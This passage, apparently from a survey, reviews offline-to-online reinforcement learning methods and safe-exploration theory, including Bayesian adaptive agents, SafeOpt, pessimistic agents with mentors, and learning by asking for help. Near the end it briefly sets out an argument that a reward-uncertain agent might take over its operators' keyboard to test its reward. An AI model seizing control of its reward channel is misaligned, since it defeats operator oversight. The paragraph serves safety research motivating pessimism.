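where $\pi^{\mathcal D}$ is the distribution of actions in the data. At the best policy for SAC's own objective, the slopes of the value and of the policy's log-probability match in this way, so the term prepares the values for SAC. If the logged actions follow a bell curve, an action two standard deviations from the centre scores 2α below the centre. As with CQL's penalty, the difference depends on how rare the action is in the data and does not shrink as the dataset grows.

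SMAC also merges familiarity with quality in a new way. It estimates the distribution of actions in successful runs, so an action can score low either because it appears only in failed runs or because it doesn't appear at all. SMAC has no separate uncertainty term to distinguish the two cases.

In all six tasks, SMAC still moved to SAC without a drop in performance, and in four of them its regret was 34% to 58% lower than the best alternative's. Every agent in the comparison collected 5,000 steps with its offline policy before fine-tuning, as in WSRL, so collecting this data was not enough on its own to prevent a drop. SMAC's offline training took about twice as long as Cal-QL's.

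### Starting from a cloned policy

Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, avoid conservative training altogether. Their method, Q2RL, starts with a policy that imitates human demonstrations. It runs this policy to measure its average return V in each state, then estimates action values by

$$\hat Q(s,a) = V(s) + \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + \alpha\,\mathcal H(s)$$

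where $\mathcal H$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. The formula assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often. With α = 1, an action that the policy takes a tenth as often scores 2.3 lower. An action that the demonstrators never thought of gets a very low value, so this estimate also confuses unfamiliar with poor.

Q2RL limits the damage by keeping two value functions. One is frozen and scores the action proposed by the cloned policy. The other keeps learning and scores the action proposed by the new policy. The agent takes the higher-scoring action. New data cannot lower the frozen values, so the agent does not abandon a good cloned action just because its estimate fell early in fine-tuning. The table gives success rates in simulation after 300,000 steps, without access to the demonstrations during fine-tuning.

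| Task | Cloned policy | CQL | Cal-QL | WSRL | Q2RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 69% | 6% | 23% | 64% | 91% |
| Turning a pen | 90% | 5% | 93% | 98% | 93% |
| Opening a door | 50% | 31% | 15% | 100% | 87% |

The kitchen dataset had only 19 demonstrations, all successful, which gives offline value learning little to learn from. WSRL did best at opening the door, but Dodeja and colleagues report that it exploited the simulator by using movements a real robot could not make.

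On a real robot arm, Q2RL inserted a peg every time, and it did 3.75 times as well as the cloned policy at assembling pipes and twice as well at sorting parts into a tray. The only other method tested on the arm was IBRL, which also combines a cloned policy with a learned one but starts with random values. IBRL matched Q2RL on the peg when it had the demonstrations, but never succeeded at the other two tasks. These results support starting from informed values, but they don't show how Q2RL compares with conservative methods on a real robot.

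### Keeping reward and uncertainty as separate goals

Of these recent fine-tuning methods, only HiP3 learns a separate value for uncertainty. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces it as an alternative to fixed penalties like MOPO's. HiP3 trains one pair of critics on predicted reward and another pair on a confidence score computed from the model's uncertainty u

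$$\hat u(s,a) = e^{-u(s,a)/1.5}$$

which is 1 when the model is certain and falls to 0.37 at u = 1.5. It then trains a pool of policies that balance the two goals differently, from bold to cautious.

Keeping several policies is useful because the best balance depends on the task. In a preliminary experiment, the most cautious policy did best when the online task matched the data, but the least cautious did best when the researchers had changed the physics and the rewards, so no single penalty weight chosen in advance would have suited both tasks.

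During fine-tuning, HiP3 chooses a policy from the pool at every step by the score

$$\hat\theta_k^{\top}s + \omega\sqrt{s^{\top}A_k^{-1}s}$$

where $\hat\theta_k$ predicts the reward of policy k from the state's features s, and $A_k$ grows as the agent uses that policy. The square root has the same form as the penalty that Jin and colleagues subtract in problems with linear features, but here the agent adds it. HiP3 is therefore optimistic about which policy to use, even when the policy itself is cautious.

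| Average score | HiP3 | MBPO (no offline training) | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 datasets, same task online | 88.6 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
| 12 datasets, changed task online | 77.3 | 59.4 | 44.3 |

On six datasets with larger changes, HiP3 averaged 66.1 and WSRL 52.9, though HiP3's performance still drops early in fine-tuning. HiP3 also gets extra information by trying out its policies on the online task before fine-tuning to choose candidates. This explains little of its lead, because on four datasets with changed tasks, a version that chose candidates from the old data alone scored 78.4 instead of 82.1.

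It is less clear how much of the lead comes from separating uncertainty from reward. A version that kept only one policy did worse on all 12 changed tasks, and one that built its pool from five fixed weightings of the two goals scored 62.6 on the same four datasets. These comparisons concern how many policies to keep and how to train them, not whether an agent benefits from looking up an action's uncertainty while it acts, which HiP3 doesn't do. Its selection rule uses only the state and the rewards each policy has earned, so the agent can learn that a cautious policy works well in some state without learning which unfamiliar actions that policy avoids there, or whether any of them are good.

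## Can an agent find out during use whether an unfamiliar action is good?

Fine-tuning changes an agent's parameters as new data come in. An agent can also learn while its parameters stay fixed, if its policy has a memory and training has prepared it for what it may find. Such an adaptive policy can try an unfamiliar action early in an episode and use the result to decide whether to keep using it.

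### Many possible environments

A fixed dataset usually leaves several environments possible. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, handle this with Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a prior P(M) over environments, and the dataset D turns it into a posterior:

$$P(M\mid D) \propto P(M)\,P(D\mid M)$$

The agent then looks for the policy with the highest average return over the posterior, where the maxmin rule would use the lowest return:

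$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[V^{\pi}_M\big]$$

The agent spends the whole episode in one of these environments without knowing which. Ghosh and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem with a hidden state, and call it an epistemic POMDP. The full state is the pair (s, M), and the agent sees s but not the environment M. A hospital may have complete records on a patient and still face such a problem, because it does not know how the patient will respond to an untried drug.

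When part of the state is hidden, the best policy generally depends on what has happened so far. Here the agent can summarise its history as a belief b, the current probability of each environment. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it updates the belief:

$$b'(M) \propto b(M)\,P_M(r,s'\mid s,a)$$

In the earlier example, the new treatment cures 90% of patients in one environment and 10% in the other, while the known treatment cures 50% in either. Nobody could use the hospital's records to tell the two environments apart, but trying the new treatment on a single patient provides good evidence. If the environments start out equally likely, one cure raises the probability of the better one to 90%, and a second raises it to 98.8%. Suppose an agent has 100 patients and gives the first one the new treatment. If that patient recovers, it uses the new treatment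 for the rest; otherwise, it switches to the known one. On average it cures about 66 patients, compared with 50 for an agent that always uses the known treatment and 70 for one that already knows the environment.

The belief update also gives the agent a reason to try unfamiliar actions. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a Bayesian agent treats an unseen action as uncertain rather than bad, and explores when the expected benefit of resolving the uncertainty exceeds the expected loss from exploring.

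### Why a fixed policy can do far worse

Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a city where most logged trips use the big roads and a few use a shorter side street. An agent that trusts those few trips takes the side street and may get stuck there, while a pessimistic agent always takes the big roads. An adaptive agent starts down the side street and turns back if it meets something unexpected.

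Suppose the big road takes 20 minutes, and the side street is equally likely to be clear, taking 10 minutes, or blocked, taking 60. Committing to the side street takes 35 minutes on average. If the driver can see after 2 minutes whether the street is blocked, and needs another 2 to get back, the adaptive plan of trying the side street and turning back if it is blocked takes 10 minutes half the time and 24 the other half, an average of 17.

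In the second example, an agent has to leave a room with four doors, three of them locked. An image shows which door is open, but the agent has learned from a limited set of images and may misread a new one. If it does, it goes to a locked door. The failed attempt does not change the state, so an agent whose policy depends only on the current state tries the same door until time runs out, while an adaptive agent tries another door.

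Making the fixed policy more cautious does not solve this. Ghosh and colleagues prove it with a corridor where the agent starts in the middle, n steps from either end. The exit is equally likely to be at either end, and every step carries a penalty of 1. An adaptive agent walks to the right end and, if there is no exit, walks back to the left end. This takes either n or 3n steps, or 2n on average. Any policy that depends only on the agent's position takes at least n²/2 steps on average. With n = 10, that is at least 50 steps, compared with 20 for the adaptive agent. A policy that always moves right never gets out if the exit is on the left, and one that flips a coin at every step takes about 300 steps on average.

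A fixed policy's worst case can't be better than its average, so choosing the fixed policy by its worst case doesn't avoid the n²/2 limit either. The adaptive policy's worst case is only 30 steps, so an agent that compares policies only by their worst cases would also prefer it. The loss in this example comes from the fixed policy's lack of memory.

### Adapting with an ensemble of value functions

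A full posterior over environments is rarely practical to compute. Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, APE-V, instead trains an ensemble of value functions and treats each one as belonging to a different possible environment. It represents the belief as a set of weights, one per value function, which are equal at the start of the episode. Given the state and the weights, the policy chooses actions with a high weighted average value. Training uses many randomly drawn sets of weights so that the policy can respond to any belief it might reach.

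The exact belief update needs the probability of each transition, which value functions don't provide. APE-V uses the error in the Bellman backup instead. Leaving out the values' own dependence on the belief, the update is

$$b'_k \propto b_k\,\exp\!\Big(-\big[Q_k(s,a) - r - \gamma\,Q_k(s',a')\big]^2\Big)$$

If two value functions start with equal weights and have errors of 0.2 and 2, the first gets 98% of the weight. But this substitute depends on the units of reward. If every reward and value were ten times smaller, the errors would be 0.02 and 0.2, and the first function would get only 51%. Random outcomes can also produce large errors for a value function that has all the averages right.

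Ghosh and colleagues tested APE-V on the locked-door task with small photographs and an ensemble of five. It succeeded more often than the non-adaptive methods, and often found the way out even when only one of the five value functions had classified the photograph correctly. Adjusting the weights of an ordinary ensemble during use also helped a lot, but less than training the agent to adapt. The agent trained to adapt had learned to try nearby doors first, which reduced how far it had to walk.

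The conservative agent in this test sometimes stood still without trying any door. Suppose one value function assigns 1 to moving right and 0 to moving up, another assigns the reverse, and both assign 0.5 to staying put. Each action averages 0.5, but the two values match only for staying put, so an agent that subtracts the difference between them from the average stays where it is.

APE-V solved 79% of unseen mazes from the video-game benchmark Procgen after training on 1,000 mazes, while a conservative ensemble solved 75%. After training on 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31% and the ensemble solved 23%.

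APE-V made little difference on D4RL. Over 11 datasets it averaged 72.7, slightly below the 73.3 of SAC-N, the pessimistic method it builds on. SAC-N uses the smallest estimate from a large ensemble. Ghosh and colleagues think these datasets rarely leave an agent several clearly different possibilities to choose between. The test also departs from the Bayesian objective, because each of APE-V's value functions is itself a pessimistic SAC-N estimate, so the agent can adapt only among pessimistic estimates.

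### Learning values for every level of caution

Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent adjust its caution during use. Their method, CCVL, gives the value function an extra input δ, the accepted chance that the estimate is too high. The value Q(s,a,δ) is the largest number q for which

$$\Pr\big[Q^*(s,a) \ge q\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

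where Q* is the action's true value under the best policy. For the three-action log, Hoeffding's inequality gives a penalty of $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, and the lower bounds are as follows.

| Action | Trials | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| B | 400 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| C | 4 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

The agent chooses A if δ is below about 0.54 and C if it is higher. The table also distinguishes the known poor action from the unfamiliar one, since B's value hardly changes with δ and C's changes a lot. An agent that stores values for all levels of δ therefore keeps this information, which a single lower bound discards.

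With neural networks, Hong and colleagues obtain these values by changing CQL. They replace its constant α with

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n(s)}}$$

where n(s) is the number of visits to the state, so the penalty shrinks as data accumulate, unlike CQL's. They estimate n(s) from the network's internal features. They also tried to estimate counts for individual actions, but those estimates did not reliably separate logged actions from unlogged ones.

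During use, the agent checks how well the values at each level of δ fit the rewards and states it observes, and favours the levels that fit best. (The printed formula gives more weight to larger errors, but the argument requires the opposite.)

This check is biased towards less caution. With a count-based penalty, the average error on a transition that matches the log is the penalty itself, which is smallest at the least cautious level. An agent that takes only familiar actions will therefore gradually become bolder, even though it has learned nothing about the unfamiliar ones. It becomes more cautious again only when something turns out worse than its bolder estimates. The method also uses one level of caution for all actions, so a bad result from one unfamiliar action makes the agent more cautious about the others too.

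Hong and colleagues first tried CCVL on a small grid with lava. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time in the training data but 15% of the time in the test, which made a short, risky path worthwhile. CCVL became less cautious over ten episodes and took the short path. CQL with a strong penalty kept to a longer path that was more common in the data.

They then compared methods on 17 Atari games. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, and a score of 100 matches DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent.

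| Dataset | CQL | Plain ensemble, adaptive | CCVL, fixed δ | CCVL, adaptive δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of DQN's training data | 56.9 | 15.2 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| 5% of DQN's training data | 105.7 | 57.2 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
| Sample of DQN's early play | 65.8 | 75.3 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

On the first two datasets, adaptive CCVL's lead over CQL is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. On the third, which contains poorer play, adaptive CCVL's 95% interval is 69 to 87, above the fixed version's 63 to 68. But REM, which averages an ensemble without subtracting a penalty or adapting, scored 73.8 there. Much of adaptive CCVL's gain on this dataset may therefore come from being less cautious, which doesn't require the agent to adjust its caution during use.

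The plain ensemble did poorly on the first two datasets. Hong and colleagues suggest that its members' strategies were too similar, so switching between them helped little.

### A bandit with one unknown arm

NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", is the penalty-free method of Ni and colleagues that uses long simulated runs. It aims at the Bayesian objective directly. Ni and colleagues introduce the idea with a two-armed bandit. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The log contains many pulls of arm 0 and none of arm 1, and the agent then gets 100 pulls of its own. They trained an ensemble of reward models on the log, and the models disagreed roughly ten times as much on arm 1 as on arm 0.

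A conservative agent subtracts λU from each simulated reward, where U is the models' disagreement about the arm. Suppose U is 0.03 for arm 0 and 0.3 for arm 1, so the penalty on each pull is 0.27λ larger for arm 1. Even if arm 1 gave a reward every time, its average reward would be only 0.5 higher than arm 0's. With λ above about 1.9, the agent therefore always pulls arm 0, whatever arm 1's true reward rate is. Giving this agent a memory wouldn't help, because U depends only on the original log. The fiftieth pull of arm 1 would get the same penalty as the first, even if the first 49 had all given rewards.

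The Bayesian agent has no penalty. It trains on simulated bandits in which arm 1 is sometimes better than arm 0 and sometimes worse, and it learns to test arm 1 before settling on either. A simple version of this policy pulls arm 1 five times, then stays with it if at least three of those pulls gave a reward. The table gives the expected reward from 100 pulls.

| Arm 1's true rate | Always pull arm 0 | Test arm 1 first |
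|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 47.7 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 45.9 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 66.9 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 89.7 |

Testing loses more reward when arm 1's rate is 0.3 than when it is 0.1, because after five pulls the agent is more likely to mistake a slightly worse arm for a better one. The expected loss never exceeds about 4.2, while the expected gain can be more than ten times as large. If every rate is equally likely, testing yields an average reward of 60.2, compared with 62.5 for an agent that knows arm 1's rate in advance. Similarly, Ni and colleagues' trained agent does slightly worse than the conservative agent when arm 1 is worse, and much better when arm 1 is better.

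They also prove that the policy with the best average performance can beat the policy with the best worst-case performance by a definite margin. They prove this by constructing a pair of bandits where it happens, so the proof doesn't show how often it happens with real datasets.

### Practising in learned models

For longer tasks, NEUBAY builds 100 models of the environment and trains the policy in runs simulated by them. It draws one model at the start of each run and keeps it until the end. Many earlier methods switch models at every step, which would make adaptation pointless because the agent could not use its early observations to infer which model produces the later steps. The policy uses a recurrent network, which has a memory, to keep track of the run so far.

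A run ends when the models disagree more than they do on any state-action pair in the log. When Ni and colleagues used a stricter cutoff, the 90th percentile of disagreement on the logged pairs, most runs lasted ten steps or fewer, and the average score on the 12 D4RL running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Using only five models lowered the average from 80.1 to 65.9.

The cutoff also limits what the agent can learn about testing unfamiliar actions. Ni and colleagues did not use the cutoff in the bandit. If they had, every simulated run would have stopped at the first pull of arm 1, since the models disagree far more about arm 1 than about anything in the log. The agent could never have practised testing the arm several times before choosing. In longer tasks, NEUBAY can practise adapting to moderate differences between its models, but for the least familiar actions it has to rely on value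 estimates.

*Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) starts from the same idea of a hidden environment but uses the learned models to plan while the agent acts.

### How well NEUBAY performs

The table breaks down NEUBAY's results on the 33 datasets and compares its average scores with those of the best competing method. The comparison in the last two rows includes only model-based methods.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competing method |
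|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running tasks | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running tasks (narrower data) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, a simulated robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY is therefore competitive on the D4RL running tasks but clearly behind on the other three benchmarks. Judging from the bandit, it should do best when the log contains few good actions, but the results only partly fit this. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage.

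Although an agent trained on narrow data should have the most left to discover during use, its models also have the least data to learn from. AntMaze gives a reward only at the goal, and in the failures Ni and colleagues examined, the agent often stayed near the start or ran into nearby walls.

Restoring a penalty helped in some tasks. It raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8 on the medium hopper dataset and from 24.5 to 48.2 on the random one, but the two tasks needed different penalty weights. Averaged over the D4RL running tasks, a small penalty made almost no difference, and the largest one lowered the score from 80.1 to 57.4. On the four AntMaze datasets where NEUBAY had some success, its average fell from 43.2 to 12 or less with every penalty tested.

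To see how much the memory contributes, Ni and colleagues also trained a version whose policy sees only the current state. It averaged 75.8 on the D4RL running tasks, not far below the full method's 80.1, and did slightly better than the full method on the NeoRL tasks. Most of NEUBAY's performance on these tasks therefore does not come from finding things out during use. Memory mattered much more on one hopper dataset, where the score fell from 110.6 to 47.2 without it, and on the four AntMaze datasets, where the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3. Their explanation for the mazes is that the agent is very uncertain about the layout and has to gather information as it moves.

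These scores also depend on information that an offline agent, which has only a log, would not have. For each dataset, Ni and colleagues chose a learning rate and the share of real data in training by running the finished policies in the true environment. The competing methods follow the same practice, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Ni and colleagues suggest using the learned models to choose these settings in future.

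### Dependence on the prior

The log contains no information about arm 1, so the agent's posterior for that arm is its prior. In NEUBAY the prior is whatever the 100 networks happen to predict about untried actions. If all of them predicted a rate of 0.3 for arm 1, the agent would never test it.

The prior does not have to be very favourable for a test to be worthwhile. Suppose arm 1 pays either 90% or 10% of the time and, to keep the calculation simple, one pull reveals which. If arm 1 is the better arm, the agent gains 0.4 on each of its 100 pulls. If not, it loses 0.4 once. Testing is worthwhile if the probability q that arm 1 is better satisfies

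$$40\,q > 0.4\,(1-q)$$

which means q above about 1%. With only ten pulls left, q must be above 9%. An agent with a long time to use what it learns can therefore have a rather inaccurate prior and still make the right choice about whether to test.

An agent has a harder time recovering from a prior that leaves out the true environment. An ensemble of 100 models gives each model a probability of 1% and every other environment a probability of zero. The belief update multiplies the old probability by the likelihood of the new observation, so a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees. Ni and colleagues' proof therefore assumes that the posterior includes the true environment. A policy that uses a neural network as its memory doesn't apply Bayes' rule exactly and may still respond sensibly to something none of its models predicted, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

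### Surviving the test

In all these examples, the agent can still act after a bad result. The driver can turn back, a locked door leaves the others available, and a poor pull costs at most one unit of reward. Suppose instead that the bad version of arm 1 pays nothing and ends the episode on the first pull. A failed test would then cost the agent the 50 units it could have earned from arm 0, and the condition becomes

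$$40\,q > 50\,(1-q)$$

so q must be above 56% instead of 1%. Memory is no use here, because after a bad result the agent has no later decision to improve.

A Bayesian agent can take this danger into account only if its models predict it. The log may contain no example of it, particularly if the people who collected the data avoided dangerous actions. Ni and colleagues avoid part of the problem in NEUBAY's benchmarks by assuming that the agent already knows which states end an episode, such as those in which the robot has fallen. An agent outside a simulator may not know this. Even with an accurate posterior, an agent that maximises average reward would test arm 1 in this example when the chance that the pull ends the episode is as high as 44%. Ni and colleagues therefore recommend NEUBAY for settings that permit adaptation during use, and suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety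 is critical.

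## When may a cautious agent try an action whose outcome it does not know?

An uncertainty penalty keeps an agent away from unfamiliar arms, both those that might end the episode and those that are harmless. To tell them apart, the agent needs evidence about an arm before trying it, because a fatal trial ends the episode before the agent can use the result. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with formal guarantees essentially try every behaviour and keep what works. That is reasonable only if the agent can recover from every mistake.

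*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two unknown actions. One leads to "Heaven", where every later step gives a high reward, and the other to "Hell", where every later step gives a low one. The agent cannot tell which is which. If the two rewards are 1 and 0 and the agent acts for T steps, any rule for choosing loses at least (T − 1)/2 on average in one of the two possible arrangements.

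Some earlier theory avoids this conclusion by comparing the agent's performance only with the best it could still achieve from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because every action there gives the same low reward.

### Safe, unsafe and undetermined actions

SafeOpt, an algorithm Sui and colleagues published in 2015, gets its evidence about an action from similar actions. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that the user sets a safety threshold h, and every action the algorithm tries must have a value of at least h. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar actions have similar values and gives each action an estimated value and an uncertainty. It then computes a lower and an upper bound on each action's value and keeps both.

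With a threshold of 0.40 on the mean reward, the three actions from the opening example fall into three classes.

| Action | Lower bound | Upper bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.55 | Shown safe |
| B | 0.25 | 0.35 | Shown unsafe |
| C | 0.25 | 1.00 | Undetermined |

SafeOpt only needs to separate the safe set from everything else to decide what it may try, and *Better safe than sorry* (2016) presents it this way. The upper bounds further divide the actions outside the safe set. B's whole interval lies below the threshold, while C's interval contains the threshold, so more information could move C into the safe set.

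The intervals in the table are too narrow for a serious safety decision, but the classes stay the same under the stricter penalty of $1.55/\sqrt{n}$. A's lower bound is then 0.42, which is still above B's upper bound of 0.38.

C would need only about five more trials to qualify under the original penalty if its mean stayed at 0.75, but the threshold rules out those trials. More trials of A don't help if A and C are unrelated. The agent therefore has to know something about how C resembles an action it can already try.

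### How the safe set grows

SafeOpt starts with a few actions that the user knows to be safe. The original version also assumes that an action's value changes by at most L per unit of distance. If x is already in the safe set and has a lower bound ℓ(x), another action x′ joins the set when

$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

where d is the distance between the two actions.

Suppose the actions are doses of a drug, the threshold is a cure rate of 0.40, and the rate changes by at most 0.02 per mg. If the lower bound at 10 mg is 0.45, doses up to 12.5 mg are safe to try. If trials at 12 mg then give a lower bound of 0.48, the limit rises to 16 mg, so the agent can move to higher doses while trying only those within the current limit.

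Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers two groups of actions. Potential maximizers have an upper bound at least as high as the best lower bound, so any of them could be the best safe action. Potential expanders are actions whose results might show that other actions are safe. SafeOpt tries whichever action in either group is most uncertain. It explores much like the optimistic agents described earlier, but only among actions whose lower bounds are high enough to count as safe.

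This process can't get past unsafe actions to reach better ones beyond them. If doses between 20 and 25 mg are harmful and 30 mg works very well, the agent will stop before 20 mg and never discover the better dose. The assumption about similarity also limits what the agent can gain. To judge C safe from A's lower bound of 0.45, the agent must know that their means differ by at most 0.05. But then C's mean can be no higher than 0.60, which rules out most of the improvement that made C attractive.

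Choosing L is a safety decision. If L is too large, the safe set hardly grows, and if it is too small, the agent may approve a dose at which the drug suddenly becomes toxic. Some versions don't use L. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) tunes the controller of a small drone and counts a setting as safe if the Gaussian process's lower bound is above the threshold. The assumption about similarity is then part of the model and can still be wrong. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a survey, describes a variant called StageOpt that first expands the safe region and then looks for the best action in it.

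SafeOpt evaluates each trial by its own result, so it cannot represent an action that looks harmless now but leads, many steps later, to a state the agent cannot escape.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent for such long-term dangers. The agent has a countable set of world-models, which predict observations and rewards from the whole history so far, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a fixed level β. It then follows the maxmin rule, choosing the policy with the best worst case across those models.

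Suppose an agent has four models and a choice between a familiar action and a new one.

| Model | Probability | Value of familiar action | Value of new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 |

The new action has an average value of 0.81. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps only the first three models. The new action's worst case among them is 0.6, so the agent takes it. With β = 0.98, the agent must also keep the fourth model, so it takes the familiar action instead.

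An agent like this rarely explores, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe, that can choose actions for it. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs and computes what the mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.8, the agent's worst case is 0.5 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers 15% of the time. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero.

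Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent keeps deferring whenever the mentor still seems likely to do much better, so it keeps collecting data on what the mentor does. The probable models' predictions of the results then become accurate, and the agent's worst-case estimate for acting like the mentor rises to the true value. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin at every step to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

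### Avoiding what has never happened

The safety result concerns any event E that has not happened yet, including one that nobody has thought to describe. To prove it, Cohen and Hutter construct a model $\mu_E$ that matches the true environment exactly until E happens and predicts a reward of zero forever after. As long as E has not happened, the model and the true environment fit the data equally well, so their relative probability does not change. If β is high enough for the agent to keep $\mu_E$ in its set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers another action or, if every action has a worst case of zero, defers to the mentor.

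In the hospital example, data that couldn't separate two environments put a limit on what any algorithm could achieve. Here the same property protects the agent, because no amount of uneventful experience can persuade it that E is safe. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the probability that the agent gave $\mu_E$ at the start. (Cohen and Hutter write it as the product of a constant and the starting probability of the true environment.) If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, a 95% guarantee requires β of at least 0.99999995. They suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the probability of the true environment and that of $\mu_E$ with it. But if $\mu_E$ started out a thousand times less probable than the truth, it stays that way, and β must still be at least 0.99995.

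The proof applies to any event E that has never happened, even a harmless one, and this is the main practical drawback. Switching on a lamp for the first time is such an event, and for each such event there is a model in which it ends all reward. If β is high enough to stop the agent from causing an obscure disaster, it also stops the agent from causing any harmless new event whose reward-ending model was initially at least as probable as the model of that disaster. Only the mentor can cause these events for the first time. Once the mentor has switched on the lamp and rewards continue, the data refute the model in which the lamp ends all reward, and the agent can use the lamp too.

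A related result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that its mentor would never take in the same situation. The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing more consistently among the mentor's own actions, as in the coin example. But if a hospital's doctors would never prescribe a certain drug, an agent mentored by those doctors won't discover that the drug works. The guarantee does not cover harm that the mentor causes, or an event that has already happened once.

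Cohen and Hutter also assume that the agent's models include both the true environment and the variant $\mu_E$. They ensure this by including every model a computer could run within certain limits on time and memory. The agent can therefore be built only with very simple sets of models, and they present it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. A practical ensemble may contain no model that predicts the disaster, and then even β = 0.999 adds no caution. The performance results also hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

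Cohen and Hutter also argue informally for pessimism in advanced agents. An agent may be unsure whether its reward is its operators' satisfaction or the number they type in. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain from taking over the keyboard as an experiment, since the result would show which model is right. A pessimistic agent has no reason to run this experiment, because it evaluates the takeover using the model in which doing so displeases the operators. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as motivation for their approach and say they have not settled the matter.

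### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell drop the Bayesian posterior because it is hard to compute. In their model, the agent sees an input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what to do. An action's payoff is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving all T rounds. The model assumes the agent never observes these payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe occurred. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

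They assume what they call local generalization. If the mentor's action for one input is right, using it for a nearby input costs little:

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here μ is the payoff, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and x and x′ are two inputs. Like SafeOpt's assumption, this assumption lets the agent apply what it knows to similar cases.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose rate of questions falls to zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They divide the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section gives no information about the next. Suppose L is 1 and there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and will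 be wrong in about half of them. Each mistake has an average catastrophe risk of only 1 in 40,000, but about 450,000 mistakes leave a survival chance of roughly 1 in 77,000.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. When the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region, a class is simple enough if it has finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs its policies can label in every possible way. If an adversary picks the inputs freely, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement.

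The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, queries the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that do not match the mentor's answers. This keeps the number of mistakes small. Before taking an action, the algorithm also compares the current input with earlier queries that the mentor answered with that action. If the input is too far from all of them, the algorithm queries the mentor again, which limits the harm from each mistake.

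With d as the VC or Littlestone dimension, n as the number of dimensions needed to describe an input, and σ as the limit on how concentrated the inputs are, the regret is of order

$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$$

and the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Both the total regret and the share of rounds with a question therefore fall to zero as T grows. The table shows how fast, leaving out constants and logarithms, for a million rounds.

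| Dimensions (n) | Regret factor | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With ten dimensions, the share falls to 10% only after about $10^{42}$ rounds. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the bound is of no practical use for images. The result does show that safe learning with a mentor is possible in principle.

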